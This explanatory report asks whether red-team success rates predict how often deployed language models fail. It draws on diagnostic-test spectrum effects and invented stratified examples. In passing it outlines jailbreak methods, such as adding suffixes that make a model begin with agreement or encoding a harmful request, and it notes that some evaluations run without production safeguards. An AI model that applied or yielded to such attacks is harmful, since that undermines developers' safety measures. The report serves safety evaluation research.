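# Do red-team success rates predict how a deployed model handles real requests?

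## What a red-team success rate measures

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In AI, the red team is a group of evaluators, sometimes helped or replaced by another model, who ask a language model for things its developer does not want it to produce, such as abuse directed at an ethnic group or instructions for violence. Red teams can adapt their requests to the system they are testing, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a key advantage over fixed benchmarks. Developers test models this way before release and publish many of the results as percentages in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model.

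On Challenging Prompts, an evaluation that OpenAI assembled from real user prompts on which its models had earlier misbehaved, GPT-5.1 gave a disallowed response to 15.9% of the prompts in the hate category. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found hate violations in 38 of every 100,000 replies in the ChatGPT traffic they sampled. These figures don't conflict, because they describe different collections of requests. The red-team figure also depends on how the testers produced it. The 15.9% therefore doesn't mean that one in six hateful requests from GPT-5.1's users succeeds, or that one in six of its replies is hateful.

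### How testers produce the number

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in testing for jailbreaking, the use of specially built prompts to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Testers start with a list of seed prompts, each of which states one goal, such as getting help with a phishing website. They may send a seed prompt as it is or first apply an attack to it. Some attacks add a suffix telling the model to begin its answer with words of agreement. Others encode the text, and some leave the text unchanged but change the model's settings. A human or machine judge decides whether each response counts as a failure, and the testers combine these verdicts into one success rate.

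That figure is the attack success rate, the share of red-team goals or attempts that drew what the judge considered a disallowed response. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading because the denominator is usually the number of goals, not the number of attacks. If a tester tries twenty rewordings of the phishing request and one works, many studies record one success out of one goal, so extra attempts can raise the rate even when the model hasn't changed.

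A red-team success rate depends on the judge's rules as much as on the prompts. Most jailbreaking studies define safety as refusal, but refusals can be hard to recognise. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) instructs its judge model to count a response as a refusal if it offers only a safe alternative, and as an answer if it supplies part of what the user wanted, or all of it with many warnings. A stricter or looser rule would give the same model a different score. The handling of garbled verdicts also affects the score. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) counts any judge output without the expected phrase as a non-refusal, which can lower the measured refusal rate but never raise it.

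Testers also measure the opposite failure, over-refusal, in which a model refuses a request it should have answered. The test prompts are usually harmless ones that look dangerous. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example of someone asking how not to "bomb" a test at school. XSTest, a widely used over-refusal test set, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and *Safety for Whom?* computes over-refusal on only the safe ones.

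XSTest and Challenging Prompts are both curated sets, meaning that someone wrote or selected their prompts for testing. They differ from the deployment distribution, which is the set of requests a released model receives, in the proportions it receives them. Even a set of real requests may not be representative. Every item in Challenging Prompts came from production traffic, but OpenAI picked the items because a model had failed on them, which excludes nearly all of the traffic that went well.

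### The quantity behind the number

A red-team success rate describes the particular prompts, responses and verdicts it was calculated from, but people who quote it nearly always want to make a broader claim. Statisticians distinguish the estimate, which is the measured number, from the estimand, which is the population quantity it is meant to approximate. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a drug trial in which 65% of treated patients survive three years, compared with 40% of patients on standard care. Those percentages describe the people in the trial, but calling the drug superior is a claim about patients who were never in it.

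For red teaming they define the estimand through a probabilistic threat model with three components. The first is a success criterion, *s*, which gives the correct verdict on every response, as an expert with unlimited time might give it under the developer's policy. The second is a goal distribution, *D*, which sets how likely each harmful request is to come up. The conditions, *C*, cover what the attacker knows, may change and can spend. In the simplest case, with one attempt per goal and no attack, the estimand is

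α = Pr[ *s*(*L*(*P*), *P*) = 1 ], with *P* drawn from *D*,

where *P* is a request and *L*(*P*) is the model's response to it. The list of seed prompts stands in for *D*, and the judge stands in for *s*. Either substitute can be poor.

The attack success rate depends on the judge's errors as well as the model's true failure rate, α. If the judge catches a share TPR of true failures and wrongly flags a share FPR of acceptable responses, the measured rate will average TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both truly fail half the time, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two models, one scores 60% and the other 46%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a similar case. The model's hate score on Challenging Prompts was worse than its predecessor's, which OpenAI, after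 inspecting the result, attributed to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. OpenAI's policy permits such translations, so the judge had counted acceptable responses as failures.

A mismatch in *D*, the goal distribution, is harder to notice because it need not involve any error. If *D* changes, α becomes a different quantity, and a perfect judge will still measure that quantity correctly. One choice of *D* that Chouldechova and colleagues mention, the harmful prompts that appear in actual conversations with a deployed system, would tie α to ordinary use. Dataset developers usually draw up a list instead, using what Chouldechova and colleagues call "rather arbitrary heuristics". Some lists contain requests that no policy forbids. A larger list of the same kind narrows the margin of error around the α for curated prompts but doesn't bring it closer to the α for real use.

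Test conditions also differ from deployment. OpenAI runs Challenging Prompts on the model without the filters and other safeguards used in its products. Anthropic likewise leaves out the real-time probes and monitoring it uses in production when it runs its main safety evaluations of Claude Opus 5. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) concludes more generally that a harm rate is not a property of a model. The rate depends on how testers try to draw out the harm, how they score it, what attacker they assume and how they sample, so changing any of these can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

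### Refusal as a diagnostic test

The terms medicine uses for diagnostic tests fit a model's refusals fairly well, because both sort cases into two kinds and sometimes get them wrong. In this analogy, the request is the patient, harmfulness is the disease, and a refusal is a positive test result. A test's sensitivity is the share of sick people it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears.

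| | Harmful request (disease present) | Harmless request (disease absent) |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses (test positive) | correct refusal; share = sensitivity | over-refusal; share = 1 − specificity |
| Model answers (test negative) | attack success; share = 1 − sensitivity | correct answer; share = specificity |

Attack success is therefore one minus sensitivity, calculated over harmful requests only, and over-refusal is one minus specificity, calculated over harmless requests only. Neither rate measures how common harmful requests are, which is one reason the same model can fail on 15.9% of hard prompts and produce 38 violations per 100,000 replies. The second figure is a production rate, and its denominator is all sampled replies, including those to harmless requests.

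The table also shows why an attack success rate means little without the over-refusal rate. A model that refused every request would have perfect sensitivity but would be useless. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses signal detection theory to describe this trade-off with two numbers. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests refused, *F* the share of harmless requests refused, and *z* the function that turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. The separation, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), measures how well refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The criterion, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], measures the model's overall bias against refusing.

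Suppose a model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, so that its attack success rate is 16% and *d′* is about 2.64. Its developer then makes it refuse more readily, without making it better at telling the two kinds apart. If this moves *c* to zero and leaves *d′* unchanged, attack success falls to about 9% and over-refusal rises to about 9%. A reader who saw only the attack success rate would conclude that the model had become safer. Developers are aware of this problem. Anthropic reports the rate of harmless responses to clearly harmful prompts together with the over-refusal rate on clearly benign ones, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones.

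The analogy has limits. Unlike patients, who don't disguise their disease to get past the test, attackers disguise their requests, so a stronger attack lowers the sensitivity itself. A model may also answer a dangerous question in a way that does no harm. OpenAI's main metric is now the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within policy, whether or not it declined. For harmful requests, a "positive test" therefore has to include any response that withholds the disallowed content. The hate category of Challenging Prompts also includes translation requests, so not every item is truly harmful, and the failure rate only approximates one minus sensitivity.

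### Three uses of a red-team result

The simplest use of a red-team result is to prove that a failure exists. One response with working instructions for an attack shows that the model can produce them, regardless of how strange the prompt was or how it was sampled, and the developer can then fix the problem. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, particularly if the team had little access or few resources.

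A test result can prove that a model can fail and also be evidence for the lower of two possible failure rates. Suppose a tester runs 520 independent prompts and sees one failure. If the model failed on 1% of such prompts, we would expect about five failures, so by Kaur's formula the result favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by nearly seven to one.

Red-team results can also be used to compare models. The prompts don't need to resemble real traffic for this, as long as both models face the same goals under the same conditions and the judge errs equally on both. OpenAI says its tables are meant to show relative performance. On the harassment prompts in Challenging Prompts, for instance, the failure rate was 29.4% for GPT-5.1 and 17.8% for GPT-5.5. The comparison is less fair when prompts were chosen because one of the models failed on them. OpenAI acknowledges this problem with a separate set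 of jailbreak prompts in the GPT-6 Astra card. Attackers had designed those prompts to defeat earlier models, so OpenAI expected the earlier models to refuse fewer of them.

The most ambitious use of a red-team success rate is to forecast how often a failure will happen once people are using the model, and the rest of this report is about that use. OpenAI rules it out for Challenging Prompts, writing, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic". Since the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI has published a separate estimate for this purpose, made by having the new model rewrite the last reply in a broad sample of recent conversations. For harassment, GPT-5.5's failure rate was 17.8% on Challenging Prompts and an estimated 0.056% or so of conversation turns, a difference of about three hundred times.

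Kaur lists three requirements for any inference from test to deployment: the sample must be large enough to separate signal from noise, the test inputs must represent the deployment distribution, and good performance must reflect something general about the model, not familiarity with the test. Curators deliberately break the second requirement because, at the production rate Williams and colleagues measured, a random sample of 1,000 GPT-5.1 replies would contain, on average, fewer than one hate violation to study.

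## Clinical studies of tests tried on the wrong mix of patients

Red-team curators look for prompts on which a model is likely to fail, but developers of new diagnostic tests often first tried their tests on people who were easy to diagnose. Around 1970, many doctors hoped that a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some tumours release, would detect bowel cancer. Its developers had found the antigen in 35 of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum. The test did much worse on people with small, early tumours, and it also gave positive results in smokers and people with other diseases.

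Ransohoff and Feinstein used the test as one of two examples in 1978, when they asked why so many diagnostic tests had seemed promising at first but proved worthless. One reason they gave was that researchers had studied too narrow a range of people with and without the disease, according to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016). The proportions of different kinds of patients in a sample are its case mix. When a test's sensitivity or specificity changes with the case mix, the change is now called a spectrum effect.

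### Why easy cases flatter a test

Case-control studies are the most prone to this problem. Researchers recruit one group of people known to have the disease and another known not to have it, then give everyone the test. The two groups tend to be the "sickest of the sick" and the "wellest of the well" (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013, *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*). Sensitivity rises because severe disease is easier to detect, and specificity rises because healthy volunteers rarely have anything that resembles the disease.

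Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an invented test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and sore throats. The test has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% in a case-control study of 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from the orthopaedic clinic. In a study of the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. The table applies each pair of figures to 1,000 of a family doctor's patients, 100 of whom have a bacterial infection.

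| | Infected (100 patients) | Not infected (900 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 97 by the case-control figures; 72 by the population figures | 27 by the case-control figures; 72 by the population figures |
| Test negative | 3 by the case-control figures; 28 by the population figures | 873 by the case-control figures; 828 by the population figures |

A doctor who trusted the case-control study would expect 78% of patients with a positive result to be infected. The actual share is 50% according to the population figures, and the test misses 28 infections instead of the three the doctor expected.

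The errors come mostly from borderline patients. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale. A person has diabetes, for example, if their fasting blood glucose is above a set level. Every measurement has some error, but a small error changes the diagnosis only for someone whose true value is near the cut-off. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this by giving each imaginary patient a true value and an imperfect measurement of it. Patients had the disease if their true value was 7 or more. When they moved the whole population up or down relative to the cut-off, sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30%, although the measuring instrument had not changed.

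They then split the population into two groups, one well below the cut-off and one well above it, much as a case-control study does. Sensitivity rose from 85% to 98%, and specificity from 95% to 99%. Because 20% of people were diseased both before and after the split, the whole difference came from how many people were near the cut-off.

Leaving out a few difficult patients can noticeably change a test's measured specificity in real data too. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of a blood test for acute heart failure in emergency patients who were short of breath. Of the 842 patients who did not have acute heart failure, 72 had a chronic heart condition that raised their blood levels of the substance the test measures. The test's specificity was 76% with these patients included and would have been about 82% without them.

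### How large the inflation is

Researchers measure the effect of study design by comparing studies of the same test that used different designs. They usually summarise accuracy as a diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the same odds in people without it. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 4 ÷ 0.25, or 16.

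*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) examined 184 studies of 218 tests. Case-control studies gave diagnostic odds ratios about three times as high as studies that recruited patients from a clinical population, according to the summary by Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. For the 80% test, a threefold rise would be equivalent to raising both sensitivity and specificity to about 87%. That error is serious but much smaller than the one in the invented infection example, where the two odds ratios differ by a factor of about 35. Lijmer and colleagues also found that studies that didn't describe their patients overestimated accuracy by a factor of 1.4.

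In a later analysis of 487 studies from 31 other meta-analyses, the estimated factor for studies comparing severe cases with healthy controls was 4.9. Only five studies had that design, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37. The inflation was severe for a test that detects certain bacteria and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. Together, the two analyses make substantial inflation likely on average, but they can't be used to work out a correction factor for any particular test.

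Less extreme selection also matters. Pavlou and colleagues report that, in the same 31 meta-analyses, accuracy was about 50% higher in studies that did not enrol every eligible patient in turn. Kohn and colleagues give the example of emergency doctors using bedside ultrasound to look for blood clots in the leg. Two studies, with 146 patients in total, enrolled whoever was convenient and found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. A third study enrolled 183 consecutive patients and made the doctors choose yes or no even when the scan was ambiguous. It found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Kohn and colleagues suspect that the earlier studies had left out the ambiguous scans.

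Selection can also lower measured accuracy. In the 487 studies, diagnostic odds ratios were about half as high when researchers chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test rather than because of their symptoms. One plausible reason is that doctors treat obvious cases without testing and don't test people who are very unlikely to be ill, so they refer the uncertain ones. Red-team curators who discard prompts that every model handles well produce a similar sample.

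### One smear test in two kinds of clinic

Studies being compared may differ in more than their patients. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, largely avoided this problem by analysing a single French study of the cervical smear test. Of its 1,781 women, 1,320 were attending for routine screening and 461 had come to a referral clinic because an earlier smear was abnormal. Every woman also had a colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix, with a biopsy if it showed anything abnormal, so the choice of whose disease status to check didn't depend on the smear result.

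| | Women with disease | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 5% | 70% | 94% |
| Referral clinic | 62% | 93% | 60% |

In the referral clinic, the smear detected more of the disease but had a much higher rate of false positives. Applying the referral figures to the 1,250 healthy women in the screening group would predict about 500 false positives, but there were only about 75. Pooling the two groups gives a sensitivity of about 88% and a specificity of about 90%, a combination that neither clinic had.

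Some of the difference came from the people reading the smears. In routine practice they knew each woman's history, and they may have been readier to see abnormal cells in a woman who had been referred. Elie and Coste also had results from two pathologists who read the smears without that information and settled their disagreements. On this reading, specificity was 92% in screening and 77% in the referral clinic, so the gap shrank from 34 percentage points to 15. The second reading was also more careful, so the change can't be put down to blinding alone. The remaining gap is hard to explain without the difference between the two groups of women.

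### Prevalence as a clue to the mix

Doctors seldom know the full case mix of a published study, but they can usually find out its prevalence, the share of patients who had the disease. If prevalence reliably predicted accuracy, they could use it to choose the right figures for their own clinic. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses. Sensitivity or specificity was significantly associated with prevalence in about a third of them. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rose, but the changes were sometimes much larger. For a type of CT scan that detects clots in the lungs, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58% as prevalence rose from 25% to 82%.

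A much larger analysis, of 6,909 studies, later found the same pattern for specificity and a clear one for sensitivity. Compared with studies in the lowest quarter for prevalence, those in the highest quarter had 1.47 times the odds of detecting a true case and 0.47 times the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the lowest quarter would have about 85% and 81% in the highest.

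Prevalence predicts accuracy because places where a disease is common also tend to have sicker patients, and people without it whose symptoms look more suspicious. Prevalence itself can't cause the changes in accuracy. Sensitivity, for example, is calculated only from people who have the disease, so adding more patients of the same kind doesn't change it.

The tendency for sensitivity to rise after referral to a specialist has many exceptions. *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 tests in patients who had and had not been referred. All seven signs and symptoms studied were more sensitive before referral, by 3 to 30 percentage points, although most of the confidence intervals overlapped. Rapid influenza tests were also more sensitive before referral, by 21 points, whereas ultrasound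 for sinusitis was 22 points less sensitive. Two rapid tests for throat infection performed about equally well in both groups. Vijfschagt and colleagues concluded that the differences follow no universal pattern, which rules out a general formula for converting a specialist's figures into a family doctor's.

### Bias or effect

Researchers have disagreed about whether to call this "spectrum bias". "Bias" implies a wrong result, but a study of severely ill patients may correctly measure a test's sensitivity in such patients. Mulherin and Miller raised the issue in 2002, and Usher-Smith and colleagues side with those who prefer "spectrum effect", because a test's performance really varies among groups of patients. They give the example of an exercise test for heart disease. Among people with low or normal blood pressure, a positive result was 17 times as likely in those with the disease as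 in those without it, compared with only 3.8 times as likely among people with high blood pressure.

Elie and Coste keep both terms, calling any variation in sensitivity or specificity between groups an effect, and calling it a bias only if it also changes the likelihood ratios. The positive likelihood ratio, sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), is the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds of disease, so a doctor who uses the wrong ratio will give a patient the wrong probability. In the routine reading of the smears, the ratio was 12.3 in screening and 2.3 in the referral clinic, which is a bias by this definition. Age affected sensitivity and specificity in the same reading but had no independent influence on the likelihood ratios, so it produced only an effect.

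Kohn and colleagues still say "bias" to mean that the patients in a study differ from those in clinical practice. The word seems fair for the most artificial case-control studies, such as one that measures the specificity of a throat-infection test on orthopaedic patients. The figure is correct for those patients, but no doctor plans to give them the test. "Effect" describes most other studies better, because the error arises only when someone applies the figure to a different group. "Effect" also suits GPT-5.1's 15.9% failure rate on hate prompts, which is valid for the prompts that OpenAI chose.

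### When a separate control group does little harm

Inflation is common in case-control studies but not inevitable. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies of a test that looks for the DNA of tuberculosis bacteria in samples from the spine. Sensitivity was 77% and specificity close to 100%. When the four studies that had recruited separate control groups were excluded, specificity was 99% and sensitivity was 80%, although sensitivity should have fallen if those studies had inflated it. With only five studies left, though, the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so a sizeable distortion could have gone undetected.

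It makes sense that specificity stayed the same, because bacterial DNA is usually either present in a sample or absent from it, and a patient with a different spinal disease is not much more likely to have it than a healthy person. The reference standard, the method used to decide who really has the disease, mattered far more. When Ye and colleagues included only studies whose reference standard was growing the bacteria in a laboratory, specificity dropped to 62%, probably because the cultures missed true infections that the DNA test found. In red teaming, the judge is the reference standard, and a poor judge could likewise matter more than a poor choice of prompts.

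Reviewers of other tests have reported similar results. In *Clinical accuracy of instrument-based SARS-CoV-2 antigen diagnostic tests* (2024), leaving out the case-control studies barely changed accuracy, with sensitivity at 76.6% and specificity at 98.5%. *Accuracy of Smartphone Camera Applications for Detecting Atrial Fibrillation* (2020) found no significant difference in sensitivity between case-control and other studies, but its reviewers warned that they probably had too little data to detect one. Across the wider literature, *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) lists case-control design among the sources of bias and variation with consistent evidence.

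Sometimes researchers have no practical alternative. In a conference abstract included in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (Gopalakrishna, Langendam and colleagues, 2017), Hyde and colleagues discuss hearing tests for schoolchildren. They turned to a case-control design because hearing loss is so rare at that age. If one child in 1,000 had the condition, a study of unselected children would have to test about 50,000 to find 50 cases. Red-team curators also study rare failures, so they can make the same defence.

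Researchers can recruit cases and controls separately without inflating a test's measured accuracy, provided both groups come from the people who would actually take the test. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, started with 1,295 consecutive patients whom doctors suspected of having a blood clot in the leg. They drew samples from this group with one to four controls per case, taking 100 samples at each ratio. Because the controls also had suspicious symptoms, the estimates closely matched those from the full group. For one blood test, 30% of positive results were correct in the full group. The median in the samples was also 30%, after the researchers adjusted for the proportion of controls they had drawn.

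### Radiology's collections of hard cases

Radiology AI has produced the same kind of inflated test results. Pavlou and colleagues note that developers often validate image-reading algorithms on clear cases and clear controls, leaving out other conditions that can mimic the disease in practice. But radiologists also build a very different kind of test set, which is the closest thing in medicine to a red-team set.

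In a reader study, several radiologists interpret the same collection of old images, whose correct diagnoses are known, so that researchers can compare two imaging techniques or two ways of reading. If five women in every 1,000 who attend breast screening have cancer, each radiologist would have to read 10,000 sets of images from a random collection to see 50 cancers. Researchers therefore enrich the collection with extra cancers. They may also favour subtle cancers and harmless growths that look malignant, because radiologists read easy images correctly with either technique, so researchers learn little from those images about which technique is better.

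Adding ordinary cancers shouldn't change sensitivity, unless radiologists notice how common cancer is in the collection and become quicker to report it. Adding subtle cancers lowers sensitivity, and adding harmless lookalikes lowers specificity. In the heart failure study, for example, the figures imply that the blood test was negative for only about one in eight of the 72 patients with a chronic heart condition. If a researcher had enriched the sample until such patients made up half of those without acute heart failure, specificity would have fallen from 76% to about 50%.

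Researchers enrich collections to compare techniques, but enrichment also changes the size of the difference they measure. Suppose an old technique finds 95% of obvious cancers and 40% of subtle ones, while a new technique finds 95% and 60%. If four in five cancers in the clinic are obvious, the old technique finds 84% overall and the new one finds 88%. In an enriched collection where only one in five is obvious, they find 51% and 67%. The ranking is still correct, and the wider gap makes the difference easier to detect, but it exaggerates how much patients would gain.

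The enriched collection can also rank the two techniques in the wrong order. If the new technique found only 85% of obvious cancers, it would find 80% of all cancers in the clinic, fewer than the old technique, but it would still find more in the enriched collection, 65% compared with 51%. Likewise, a model that does better than another on hard prompts could do worse on ordinary requests, even if the same judge scored both without error.

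Many red-team and over-refusal sets resemble these enriched collections. Disguised harmful requests correspond to the subtle cancers, and XSTest's safe prompts that sound dangerous correspond to the harmless lookalikes. Such sets should make a model look worse than it is in use, both at refusing harmful requests and at answering safe ones, which is the reverse of what happened with carcinoembryonic antigen. A list of blunt requests for bomb-making instructions is more like a ward of patients with advanced cancer. A model could refuse every one and still miss the vaguer harmful requests that real users send.

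An unrepresentative set can still be informative if the direction of the distortion is known. Kohn and colleagues point out that if a test raises many false alarms among healthy medical students, it will surely do so among patients with confusing symptoms. For a hard prompt set, a good result supports a similar inference. A model that refuses nearly all of the disguised requests will probably refuse plainer ones too, provided that real users don't send anything harder. A bad result on the same set doesn't show that the model will fail on real requests, because those may be plainer ones that it already refuses.

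## How the mix of requests links a curated rate to a deployment rate

A model's curated and deployed failure rates can differ by a factor of hundreds even if it handles every kind of request in exactly the same way in both places. To see why, divide the requests into strata, which are groups of similar requests, such as plainly worded harmful ones. Suppose stratum *k* makes up a share *p*ₖ of deployed requests, and the model fails on a share *f*ₖ of that stratum. The stratum then contributes *p*ₖ × *f*ₖ to the overall failure rate. Each request belongs to exactly one stratum, so the contributions add up to the whole:

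deployed rate = Σ *p*ₖ *f*ₖ

A curated set has its own shares, *q*ₖ, and the same reasoning gives

curated rate = Σ *q*ₖ *f*ₖ

Each line on its own is arithmetic and holds for any model. Using the same *f*ₖ in both lines is an assumption. It is reasonable only if the requests in a stratum are about equally hard in the curated set and in deployment, the model runs under the same conditions, and the same judge scores its responses. If so, the whole gap between the two rates comes from differences in each stratum's share of requests.

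### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A curated set of 1,000 prompts contains 800 harmful requests combined with an attack, 150 harmful requests without one, and 50 borderline requests, which have an acceptable answer, though the model sometimes goes beyond it. All three kinds are rare in deployment, and the model never fails on any other kind of request.

| Stratum | Share of curated set | Share of deployed requests | Failure rate | Failures per 1,000 curated prompts | Failures per 100,000 deployed requests |
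|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-wrapped | 80% | 0.02% | 30% | 240 | 6 |
| Plain harmful | 15% | 0.5% | 2% | 3 | 10 |
| Borderline | 5% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.2 | 12 |
| Everything else | 0% | 96.48% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 243.2 | 28 |

The model fails on 24.3% of the curated set and 0.028% of deployed requests, so the curated rate is nearly 870 times the deployment rate. The example is plausible, since GPT-5.1's failure rates for hate on hard prompts and in production differ by a factor of about 420.

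The two rates also come from different failures. Wrapped prompts cause 99% of the failures in the curated set but only 21% of those in deployment. The model rarely fails on borderline requests, but they cause the most failures in deployment because users send 150 of them for every wrapped prompt. If the developer halved the failure rate on wrapped prompts, the curated rate would drop from 24.3% to 12.3%, while the deployed rate would drop only from 28 to 25 per 100,000. Halving the failure rate on borderline requests would lower the deployed rate to 22 per 100,000 but barely change the curated rate.

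The deployed rate can also change when the model doesn't. If someone posted a popular attack online and the share of wrapped requests rose tenfold, to 0.2%, the deployed rate would rise to 82 per 100,000, while the curated rate would still be 24.3%. Nobody knows such shares precisely. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which well-known jailbreak patterns appeared in about 1% of exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of about a million exchanges with ChatGPT. With that share, the example's deployed rate would be about 320 per 100,000. WildChat's users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats, so they may not be typical.

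An evaluator who knows every share in the table but only the overall curated rate can't calculate the deployed rate. If all the failures came from wrapped prompts, the deployed rate would be about 6 per 100,000. If the model failed on every plain and borderline request and on 5.4% of wrapped ones, the curated rate would be the same, but the deployed rate would be about 3,500 per 100,000. The evaluator needs a failure rate for each stratum, and a curated set may give a poor estimate for the stratum that matters most. The 50 borderline prompts would produce 0.2 failures on average, and the whole set estimates the deployed rate less precisely than 100 equally weighted prompts would.

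The zero in the fourth row is also an assumption. If the model failed on one in 10,000 of the remaining requests, that would add nearly 10 failures per 100,000 total requests, which is more than the wrapped prompts cause, and none of them could show up in the curated set.

### When two models change places

Let model A be the one in the example. Model B resists attacks better but slips more often on plain and borderline requests.

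| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, attack-wrapped | 30% | 15% |
| Failure rate, plain harmful | 2% | 4% |
| Failure rate, borderline | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Curated rate | 24.3% | 12.6% |
| Deployed rate per 100,000 | 28 | 47 |
| Deployed rate per 100,000 with ten times as many wrapped requests | 82 | 74 |

B fails about half as often as A on the curated set, but about 1.7 times as often in deployment. The two models would tie if wrapped requests made up about 0.15% of traffic, and a wave of attacks that pushed the share above that would put B ahead again.

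Such a swap is possible only if each model does better than the other in at least one stratum. A table of failure rates by stratum is much more useful than an overall rate because readers can apply their own mix of requests to it.

Yu and colleagues don't remark on it, but two models in their figures swap places once refusal rates are weighted by how common each kind of request is. They took refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark of harmful requests, and multiplied each model's non-refusal rate by how common that kind of request was in WildChat. Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, refused 84% of the whole benchmark, compared with 71% for the small version of Llama 3. In an equal average of the four categories that Yu and colleagues weighted, Opus still refused slightly more, at 85% to 83%. But when the weighted figures are added up, unrefused harmful requests make up 2.0% of all requests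 for Opus and 1.4% for Llama. The order changes because sexual content made up nearly 6% of WildChat, far more than self-harm, hate or violence, and Opus refused only 69% of the benchmark's sexual requests, while Llama refused 80%.

Yu and colleagues' weighting preserves model rankings within a category, where it multiplies every model's rate by the same number, but it can change the rankings by total, contrary to what they write. The totals are also rough, because the benchmark's sexual prompts may be harder or easier than the ones in WildChat, and answering a sexual request doesn't always break a developer's rules.

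In OpenAI's figures, two more pairs of models appear to switch order between Challenging Prompts and production. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the failure rate on the sexual-content prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, but Williams and colleagues found that the production rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate on the violent-wrongdoing prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the production rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

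The evidence for a true swap is stronger for violent wrongdoing than for sexual content. The production figures come from different months, so users may have changed what they asked for between releases. Williams and colleagues replayed earlier conversations with the newer model and correctly predicted that violent wrongdoing would fall. They also expected sexual content to fall, but it rose, which suggests a cause other than unrepresentative hard prompts. Even for violent wrongdoing, small percentages on a hard set can change by chance.

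Reweighting a fixed set of results isolates the effect of the mix more cleanly. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) did this for 14 models on four major benchmarks, using weights that accounted for how closely related the prompts were. Changing only the weights shifted scores by up to 10% and ranks by up to five places. The weights did not reflect deployment, so the result shows that ranks can depend on the mix of prompts, but not which ranking is right for real use.

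When two published rankings disagree, the cause may be the scoring method rather than the prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, ran 13 open models on the prompts of five safety benchmarks and scored all the responses with each benchmark's own method. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but one model tuned for finance moved across nine positions. Changing the scoring method moved the measured rates more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points compared with 9.9. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call that comparison suggestive because they had few models. One benchmark's method rated 97% of the responses to its own prompts unsafe, while another's rated about 12% of the same responses unsafe.

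### What a clean result leaves open

Unequal shares remain a problem even when a model passes every test. Kaur shows this with an extreme case, in which a group of requests makes up almost none of the test distribution and almost all of the deployed one. If the model fails on those requests and on nothing else, it will almost certainly pass the test and then fail nearly all the time in use. Real cases won't be that bad, but the example shows that without some assumption linking the two distributions, a clean test result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment.

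A clean result on a curated set can put an upper bound on the deployed failure rate if evaluators know the deployed shares and failure rates carry over within each stratum. Suppose a model passes all 1,000 prompts in the invented set. Its failure rate on prompts with that mix is then below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Among the three tested strata, borderline requests have the highest ratio of deployed share to curated share, at 3% to 5%, or 0.6. The deployed failure rate from the tested strata is therefore below about 0.6 × 0.3%, or 180 per 100,000, with the same confidence.

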